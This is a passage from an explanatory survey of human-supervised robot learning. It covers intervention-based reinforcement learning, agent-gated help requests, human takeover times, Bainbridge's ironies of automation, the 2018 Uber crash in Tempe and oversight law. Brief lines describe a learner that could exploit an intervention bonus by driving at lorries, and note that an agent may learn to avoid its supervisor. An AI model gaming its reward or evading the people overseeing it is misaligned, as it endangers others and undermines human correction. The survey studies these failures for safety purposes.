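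In one of OHP-RL's tasks, the arm has to press a bell from above without knocking it over. The gate opened widest near the bell, where a sideways approach would tip the bell over. With a constant gate of 0.5, success fell from 100% to 76%. Without the task reward, it fell to 34%, which suggests that corrections alone were not enough to teach the task.

### Encouraging exploration where people steer

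Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about where to explore and gives a small bonus for each step under human control. With an ordinary critic, this would create the problem described for PVP. The bonus for emergency braking would also raise the estimated value of the actions that led up to it, so the car would learn to drive at lorries.

Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, has the target

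r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The estimate of future reward comes from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus, so the bonus counts only at the step where the person acted. In a small grid world, a version with one critic overestimated the value of states across the grid and got stuck, while the version with two critics reached the goal. The bonus also loses influence as interventions become rarer. A weak imitation term remains because even imperfect corrections are more useful at first than random movements.

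Four people then supervised Q-OIL and five other methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. With so few steps, this is weak evidence against RLIF in general, but it suggests that real interventions may be a poorer signal than those of RLIF's simulated supervisors. In a separate test with simulated corrections, HG-DAgger was competitive when the supervisor was perfect but became less so as the supervisor got worse.

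Whereas RLIF penalises the step before the takeover, *ROVE* puts a 500-point penalty at the end of the operator's adjustment phase, so that the hesitant movements count as part of the failure and only the later recovery counts as good. Every other step incurs a 1-point penalty, which favours quick completion.

Its critic also gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. Suppose that half of the attempts from some state end with a score of −100 and half with −20. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −60. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the critic learns −28 instead. This keeps clumsy recoveries from hiding that a good one is possible, but it can also make a state look safer than it is when the good outcomes were luck.

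### Comparing the evidence

All five methods come with tests on physical robots, but the tests differ in length and difficulty:

| Method | Real-robot tests | Example of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | 8 tasks; 15 runs per task in the final tests of four of them | Hanging a knot: HIL-SERL 0%, HG-DAgger 53%, SiLRI 100% |
| PACT | 5 tasks | Average of all five: HIL-SERL 58%, PACT 82.5% |
| OHP-RL | 3 tasks; number of runs not stated | Pushing a ball: HIL-SERL 36%, SiLRI 46%, OHP-RL 70% |
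| Q-OIL | 5 tasks; 10 to 30 runs each | Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket: imitation plus reinforcement learning 0%, Q-OIL 50% |
| ROVE | 2 tasks | Bread in the toaster: 56.7%, rising to 86.7% over three rounds |

HIL-SERL's results show why ranking methods across papers would be misleading. It succeeded in every test in its original study but never hung the knot in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Those tests let objects move up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and did not restrict the arm's rotation, so the robot had far more to explore in a limited time. The figures mainly show how fast each method learns under the conditions its developers chose.

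Some of the differences are also small for the number of runs. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. In a task where two arms pour coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and its competitor in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bottle task provides stronger evidence, since Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 runs and its competitor in none. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers during training on that task, compared with 36 for its competitor, but each method had only one training run.

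Tests under disturbance are more informative than the final success rate. When the researchers moved a bin as the arm reached for its lid, HG-DAgger's success fell from 93% to 7% and HIL-SERL's from 93% to 33%, while SiLRI's fell only from 100% to 93%. Moving the knot cut SiLRI's success from 100% to 53%, mainly because the gripper, which SiLRI trains by simple imitation, failed to close.

Mo and colleagues compared SiLRI and OHP-RL on a task in which the arm moves a small sandbag. When the supervisor guided the arm back towards a good path, SiLRI succeeded 66% of the time and OHP-RL 68%. When the supervisor only moved the arm away from danger, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30%, because it copied movements that did not advance the task, while OHP-RL's fell to 52%. So a supervisor who can only get the machine to safety can still teach it something, but both methods learned more from one who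 also knew how to do the task.

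## Deciding when to call the human

With human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, the supervisor has to watch all the time, even if the robot needs help for only a few seconds an hour, and has to guess when the robot can manage alone again. In an *agent-gated* system, a program called the gate decides when control passes to the supervisor, who can do other work until then. The gate has to detect trouble in time without calling so often that the supervisor can't get other work done.

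### Predicting disagreement

One reason to call the supervisor is that they would act differently from the learner. DAgger needs the supervisor's answer at every step. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict, from what the learner sees, whether the learner's steering will differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. SafeDAgger needs the supervisor's answer only when this network predicts a difference that large.

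The test took place in a racing simulator, and the supervisor was a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of the other cars. A policy trained only by copying could not drive reliably alone. With the gate it drove perfectly, and the supervisor had control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. The gate compared only steering, so it would have classified a learner as safe if it steered like the supervisor but failed to brake.

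A fixed threshold also ignores the surroundings, even though a steering error that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a measure called doubt. Like Kelly and colleagues' measure of uncertainty, doubt is the disagreement among several networks, in this case ten. The learner may act only if doubt is low and the networks' average command is close to the supervisor's. Menda and colleagues assume that skilled people avoid danger, so situations missing from a skilled person's demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous.

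EnsembleDAgger does not free the supervisor, though. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the expert has to supply an action at every step.

### Fewer, longer takeovers

SafeDAgger can pass control back and forth every few steps, and each switch costs time because the supervisor has to stop other work and understand what the robot is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

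burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If L is 30, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 620 units, because each takeover involves two switches. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 140.

LazyDAgger uses a stricter threshold for handing control back to the learner than for calling the supervisor. During a takeover, it also compares the supervisor's actual command with the learner's instead of relying on a prediction. In three simulated movement tasks, it needed 60% fewer switches of control on average than SafeDAgger. The method assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the supervisor, so it suits a robot folding cloth but not a car at speed.

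### Two thresholds and a budget

Disagreement with the supervisor is an imperfect sign of danger. A gripper moving through empty space can stray from the supervisor's path without harm, but the same error matters when it is grasping an object. A familiar situation can also be difficult. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls the supervisor when either novelty or risk is too high.

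Novelty is the disagreement among several copies of the policy, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q is a critic that estimates the discounted chance of reaching the goal under the robot's own policy. Because of the discount, risk also rises with distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from certain success has a risk of about 0.4.

The supervisor chooses a budget, such as calls on 1% of steps, and the system uses it to set the two thresholds. It sets the risk threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it, and sets the novelty threshold in the same way. Because either measure can trigger a call, the total can approach twice the budget. In one test with a 1% budget, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

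The budget is based on how much time the supervisor has, so a robot that is in danger on 5% of its steps gets the same budget as one that is in danger on 0.1%.

Control returns to the robot only when two other conditions hold. Its proposed command must differ from the supervisor's by less than the average difference in states the supervisor has visited, and its risk must be below the median for states the robot has visited. The robot may call at the riskiest 1% of states but regain control only in the safer half, so control doesn't return as soon as the risk dips just below the calling threshold.

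In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder:

| Method | Success alone | Success with help available | Takeovers per training attempt | Human actions per training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 24% | not tested | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 85% | 3.9 | 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 55% | 1.5 | 13 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 100% | 1.5 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 100% | 0.9 | 44 |

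ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers but more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so it saves labour only if switching control takes the human a lot of effort. The training figures cover only successful attempts. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure lowered the robot's success rate without help to 49%, so both contributed. The success rates with help come from only 20 trials per method.

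Ten people then supervised three simulated robots on the same task. With the agent-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot called, but with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots instead. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with both HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. They still steered for about half of the session (179 of 350 steps). The study shows that people can be more productive when they don't have to watch, but it did not measure how many dangerous situations the gate missed.

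### Asking with a stated error rate

Engineers can use conformal calibration to estimate how often a system will fail to ask for help when it should. A threshold on novelty or risk doesn't provide that figure. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model proposes several next steps for a robot and assigns a confidence score to each. The robot acts if only one option passes a calibrated threshold and otherwise asks a person.

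Suppose engineers have 99 example scenes and record the model's confidence in the right option for each. For an error rate of 10%, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these values, say 0.2. Someone then asks for a cup when two are on the table, and the model gives 0.55 to the red cup, 0.35 to the blue cup and 0.1 to a bowl. Both cups are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

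The right option in a new scene will pass the threshold with a probability of at least 90%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the model is often overconfident, its confidence in the right option will be low in some examples. The threshold then falls, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

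The system, called KnowNo, reached its users' chosen task completion rates with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person gives faithful help.

The stated rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. A miss rate of 1% could mean that each car in a fleet misses one hazard in 100 at unrelated times, or that every car misses its hazards on one foggy day in 100. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) notes that such a guarantee may reassure an individual user more than a company with a large fleet. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) uses a different method, based on PAC-Bayes theory, in which engineers can make the risk of getting a detector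 that performs worse than promised as small as they like.

### Why most calls are false alarms

A hypothetical gate checks each of a robot's 10,000 attempts once. It calls the human for 95% of the dangerous attempts and 5% of the safe ones. The last row of the table shows a less sensitive setting, which calls the human for 70% of the dangerous attempts and 0.5% of the safe ones.

| Dangerous attempts | Correct calls | Missed calls | False alarms | Share of calls that are correct |
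|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 499 | 3.7% |
| 20, less sensitive gate | 14 | 6 | 50 | 22% |

The gate is equally accurate in the first two rows, but when danger is rare, the 5% of safe attempts that it flags far outnumber the 95% of dangerous ones that it catches. For half of the calls in the second row to be correct, the gate could raise a false alarm in only about one safe attempt in 525. Lowering its sensitivity removes most of the false alarms but raises the number of missed dangers from one to six.

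False alarms can still be worth their cost. In the second row, the supervisor answers about 27 calls for every danger caught. If each call takes a minute and the supervisor earns $30 an hour, catching each danger costs about $14, much less than the $150 slot in the earlier example. But a gate that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per 1,000 checks would interrupt the supervisor 36 times an hour.

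As a robot learns, danger becomes rarer, so a larger share of its calls for help are false alarms. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticises fixed uncertainty thresholds for failing to adapt as the policy improves. Its method instead trains the robot to ask for help when a person would intervene.

### Confidently wrong

A robot that learned to carry opaque cups when they were always empty may be given one filled with hot coffee. The camera image looks the same, so all the copies of the policy choose the same fast movement and the estimated novelty is low. The estimated risk is low too, because the critic was trained on many examples of this movement succeeding. Lowering the thresholds would produce more calls about other cups, but it wouldn't help distinguish the full one. A person who saw the coffee being poured would know to intervene.

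An agent that calls the human only when its networks disagree won't call if they have all learned the same mistake. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun had a similar problem. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so they learned to run there and ignored the coin when it was moved. Calibration doesn't solve this if the calibration examples leave out the cases where the agent is wrong. For example, a robot calibrated only on empty cups may not call for help with a full one.

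*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, points out that an agent may show little uncertainty in a dangerous region after visiting it a few times. In their example, a simulated car heads in the wrong direction while an uncertainty-based gate gives a low probability of calling the human. A gate trained to imitate people's interventions made the opposite mistake and was likely to call at a safe moment, possibly because people had been too cautious near danger.

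An agent-gated system also keeps no record of the calls it should have made. To estimate how many it misses, engineers have to review some of the attempts in which it did not call for help.

### Learning the gate from people's judgements

Xue and colleagues train the gate in their system, AGSA, on judgements that people make after it calls them. The gate calls when its own value function predicts a better long-term result from human control. The person says whether the call was justified, steers for a few steps, and then says whether this takeover was better than the previous one. A reward model learns from these comparisons and supplies part of the gate's reward.

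The driving policy learns separately. As in RLIF, the step before each takeover gets a reward of −1, but here the gate determines when takeovers happen. The policy doesn't train on the person's actions, so it doesn't learn to copy clumsy steering.

College students tested the system in a driving simulator with random control delays. Each method trained for 20,000 steps. Human involvement includes time spent watching, and the safety cost counts events such as collisions and leaving the road.

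| Method | Human involvement | Safety cost in training | Success alone | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 87% | 55 | 0% | 8.4 |
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| AGSA | 40% | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA reduced both human labour and dangerous events during training, though its safety lead over EnsembleDAgger is small given only three runs per method. Its finished policy had a higher safety cost than RLIF's but earned about 55% more reward per drive, so the safety cost per unit of reward was about the same. A success rate of 40% is still far too low for a real car.

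Participants rated their mental effort at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.7 with RLIF, and their anxiety at 2.0 and 4.3. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower stress partly to the fact that participants were not directly responsible for safety violations. Removing that responsibility makes the work more pleasant, but safety then depends more on the gate. People judge only the calls the gate makes, so it gets no direct feedback about dangers it missed.

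### Sending the call to another program

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, have a second program answer most of the calls. It builds on HIL-SERL and looks for stalled progress. A critic estimates V, the value of the robot's situation, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Each step should raise V by a set amount, and the trigger is based on

(1 − V) × the sum of recent shortfalls

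If V should rise by 0.02 per step but stays at 0.3 for five steps, the result is 0.07, ignoring the lower weight the system gives to older steps. If V stays at 0.9 instead, the result is only 0.01. A brief drop during a difficult grasp has little effect, but a long stall triggers a recovery. The system then searches its memory of past interventions for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a good state that it reached afterwards.

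In Deng and colleagues' experiments on five tasks with a physical robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, a reduction of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, a relative improvement of 8.6%. With only 20 test attempts per task, a difference this small could be due to chance.

The October 2026 successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training whether to leave control with the policy, steer the robot back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program based on the task's structure. Reliable help could keep the policy from practising, so the system regularly makes the policy act alone for a while. It lengthens these periods after several good results and shortens them when the robot strays too far or triggers a safety stop.

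People controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL and 19% for UniIntervene in the same tests. Average success was 89.7%, versus 83.7% for both older systems. On this partly different set of tasks, UniIntervene again needed less human control than HIL-SERL but no longer had a higher success rate.

The robot did not need less help overall. A person or an automated helper controlled it for 56% of the steps, so most of the reduction in human help came from replacing it with automated help. In one task, however, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks tested, and the intervention rate does not include the work of preparing that program.

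These figures are better evidence of reduced human labour than of improved safety. Neither study reports how many collisions or damaged parts occurred during training, and a trigger based on stalled progress can miss an arm that is moving quickly towards a harmful result. The intervention rate would also fall if a gate missed more dangers. Deng and colleagues say people are still important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, and *UniIntervene++* keeps human takeover as a safety override. In a two-hour run, 0.77% is about 55 seconds of steering, but that excludes the time someone spends watching for when to use the override.

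## How attentive and how fast human supervisors are

A supervisor who rarely has to intervene must still stay ready to do so. Most measurements of how well people do this come from automated driving, where a person takes over when the software reaches its limits. These drivers do much the same job as someone supervising a reinforcement learner, although they aren't training one.

### How long a takeover lasts

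A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Drivers taking over from automated driving must also return their hands and feet to the controls (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019). *Takeover time* runs from the warning, or from the dangerous event itself, to the moment the driver intervenes, usually by braking or steering.

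Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the overall average as 2.72 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. Braking to a stop at 8 metres per second squared takes another 12 metres, so a driver with the average takeover time needs about 50 metres between the warning and the obstacle.

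Researchers can time parts of a takeover, for example by recording when the driver's eyes reach the road, but most report only the total. Comparing tasks gives a rough idea of how that time is divided. People who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, and they spent most of that noticing the sign and pressing the pedal, because they had almost nothing to understand or decide. Drivers presumably spend the other 1.9 seconds or so of an average takeover looking up, working out what is happening and choosing a response.

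| What researchers measured | Average time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a red stop sign | 0.87 s | 12 m | 29 m |
| Takeover, average of 520 results | 2.72 s | 38 m | 91 m |
| Pressing a takeover button | 3.12 s | 43 m | 104 m |
| Regaining control after pressing the button | 3.89 s | 54 m | 130 m |
| Takeover with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | 275 m | 660 m |

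The two button times come from the same experiment, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*. Its drivers took about seven seconds in total to get the car under control, or 97 metres at 50 km/h. Their reaction times ranged from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds, but the time from pressing the button to regaining control ranged from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds. A log that records only when the supervisor touched the controls can therefore make a takeover look much faster than it was.

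Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the driver understood the situation, which affects how well they then steer and brake. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) adds that many real interventions follow no request, so researchers have no warning from which to measure takeover time. Similarly, nothing tells the supervisor of a human-gated robot when to look, and a slow reaction may only mean that they noticed the problem late.

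### Slow drivers and short warnings

An average is a poor basis for a safety limit because some people take far longer than most to respond. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 12% higher than the median because a few slow responses pulled it up. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more in situations where people are slower on average.

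People took over sooner if the situation was urgent, if they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to warnings by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect.

Urgency matters partly because people take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review of 25 studies, drivers with three seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. The participants who took 19.8 seconds had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. People who take over slowly may therefore be unmotivated to act quickly rather than unable to, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues say needs more research.

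Longer warnings give drivers more time to steer and brake, because each extra second of warning lengthens the takeover by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). One review considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate. At 120 km/h, a ten-second warning means the car must detect the need for a takeover 333 metres ahead.

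Some cars on the road give drivers much less warning. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver who relied on that request and took 2.72 seconds to react would respond more than two seconds after the car had left the lane.

Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that drivers may treat an early request to take over as a false alarm, and that warning them very far in advance can make takeovers worse. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a safety margin. A driver watching a film would get an earlier warning than one watching the road. But this works only for dangers the car can predict.

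### The jobs automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem with automated factories and aircraft that also affects the supervision of learning machines. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Bainbridge argues that this leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring something that rarely goes wrong, and the automation takes away the practice they need for taking over.

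*Vigilance* decline is the loss of attention during a long watch. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth and others showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that people can't reliably monitor for rare faults by eye, so an automatic alarm with sound has to do it. The memory-card arm took an hour and a half to train, and towards the end, when it hardly needed help, its supervisor was doing much the same task as the people in these experiments.

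In *automation complacency*, by contrast, people pay less attention to a machine because they have seen it work well. This can happen at any point in a shift. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), citing evidence from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less often when failures are rare, so improving a machine can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. In a hypothetical example, a robot's dangerous errors fall from 100 to 20 per 10,000 attempts, but the share that its supervisor misses rises from 10% to 50%. Ten errors still get through, so the robot and supervisor together are no safer than before.

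Over-reliance on a machine's advice is harder to detect because the person may be paying full attention. Engineers often use a computer because it can consider more factors than a person, and more quickly, so the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Clinicians who review a program's treatment advice face the same difficulty. But people can also rely on a machine too little. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge describes, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

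Loss of skill affects how well a supervisor responds after noticing a problem. In studies of industrial process control, experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected repeatedly. Bainbridge warns that an expert who spends long enough only monitoring may come to operate the plant like a beginner. The expert then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is hardest to control, without a feel for what the process has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a supervisor in an emergency may have only seconds.

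Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising robots can have similar trouble without any loss of skill when they take over partway through a movement. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of automation in general, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The crash is evidence about supervision, not about reinforcement learning, because the car's errors had nothing to do with learning by trial and error. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that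 faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking | Looking down |
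| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected the woman early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

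When the system detected the emergency, it waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Its deceleration could also increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a limit of 7, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when it detected the emergency.

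The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no activity at that time.

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and 73 trips around the route, and had received a reward for her performance. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that its system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments. Before the crash itself, she got no useful alarm and was not watching for danger.

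The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking or steering, and so would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The average takeover time falls within that range, so a slower driver might still have hit her. But a driver who is already watching the road can skip several of the stages included in that average.

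### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with these features on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. Without any action from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes.

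Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one in autumn 2017. Before then, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Afterwards, the driver did both jobs, recording events on a tablet. Uber said it could make this change because the tablet had made recording easier, and that having one operator per car let it put more cars on the road.

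Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers therefore knew the ban was not enough. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber had no safety department, no safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

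The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Calling these "contributing" can make Uber's part sound smaller than it was. Uber had designed a car that depended on its operator in the emergencies it handled worst, and had then removed most of the safeguards against her inattention.

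### Testing the remedies

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a camera system that detects when the operator looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, the chime might have come too late during the operator's final glance. If it had sounded after she had looked down for three seconds, she would have had about three seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's analysis, she had to brake at full force about two seconds before the impact to stop in time, which would have left one second to look up, see the woman and react. Earlier warnings would have been more useful. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and reports of similar behaviour on previous trips could have led a supervisor to take her off the road before that night.

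Eye tracking also can't show whether someone understands what they are looking at. Bainbridge points out that operators who are made to write down readings to keep them alert can copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

Shorter shifts help with fatigue and vigilance but do less about complacency. Uber had let operators drive for up to ten hours, with a break after four and a half at most. It cut the limit to four hours in the driver's seat with a break after two, but two hours is still much longer than Bainbridge's half-hour. The change would probably not have prevented the death in Tempe. The operator had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, and the television show was already playing when she left the garage.

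Uber also brought back the second operator. If two people each miss 20% of dangers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both have watched the same car drive well for weeks and may have become complacent. Each may also assume the other is watching. The second person may help more by discouraging the driver from watching television on the job. The NTSB describes the second operator both as another pair of eyes and as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. It says the second operator and the attention camera together begin to address the problem.

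Another idea is to plant test events so that supervisors have something to find. Bainbridge warns against making the machine fail on purpose, because the operator will stop trusting it. Exercises on a simulator or closed course avoid this problem and give people practice in taking over. Drivers reacted faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, but that doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Uber's training already included motorised dummies as stand-ins for pedestrians.

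Planted events can also be used to measure how often a supervisor misses something. A supervisor who catches 59 out of 59 could still have a miss rate of up to 5%, at 95% confidence, and running that many tests takes 59 shifts at one event per shift. If supervisors can recognise the tests, the result will be a poor guide to how often they miss real dangers.

Better displays and alarms reduce the need to watch. Bainbridge recommends showing each value's acceptable range and sounding an alarm when the value leaves it. She also wants machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. But an alarm helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning came 2.5 seconds before the impact, about half a second before the last chance to stop. The automatic brakes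 prevented most of the simulated collisions because they didn't have to wait for the driver.

To keep operators' skills fresh, Bainbridge suggests that they control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She points out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work. A company that installs automation to save labour is unlikely to have planned for this expense.

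### When the law requires a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to resist over-reliance on the system and override it. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

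In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people often can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the policies then make matters worse. The supervisor gives everyone "a false sense of security", and an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who supervises it.

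The Tempe crash supports part of this argument, although Green writes about government decisions and Uber was a private company. When Arizona first allowed Uber's tests, it mainly required that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary, and Uber met that requirement. Uber also treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency, which made it easier to justify a car that held back from braking.

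Human oversight can still work when the danger is visible and develops slowly enough, and the supervisor is paying attention. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act before the crash. A pedestrian in the road is also easier to recognise as a danger than some of the unfair or mistaken decisions in Green's examples, which may look normal to the person checking them. Rules are open to Green's criticism if they require a supervisor but don't require anyone to check that these conditions are met.

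Article 14 partly addresses his point because it makes the designer responsible for effective oversight and lists over-reliance as a risk. It would be hard to argue that a car which sounds its alarm 0.2 seconds before a collision allows effective oversight. But knowing about over-reliance does little to prevent it. Uber's operators had learned about the system's limits and the ban on phones, and at least 18 of them still used a phone.

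The NTSB went further, urging Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing a company to test its cars, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application. It also wanted the federal government to make safety reports compulsory and assess them. When the NTSB completed its investigation, 16 companies had submitted such a report voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. These proposals are consistent with Green's point that the presence of a supervisor proves little, but they keep the supervisor and require the company to plan for the ways that person can fail.

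No plan can make a person react in half a second to something they have only just seen. Bainbridge says that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning must have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She says engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

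## How a learning agent responds to being overridden

Even a supervisor who intervenes at the right moment changes the data the agent learns from. The record of an overridden step combines a situation the agent got into with an action the supervisor chose. Depending on how the algorithm uses these records, the agent may learn to avoid the supervisor or to rely on being rescued.

### When a stop changes the task

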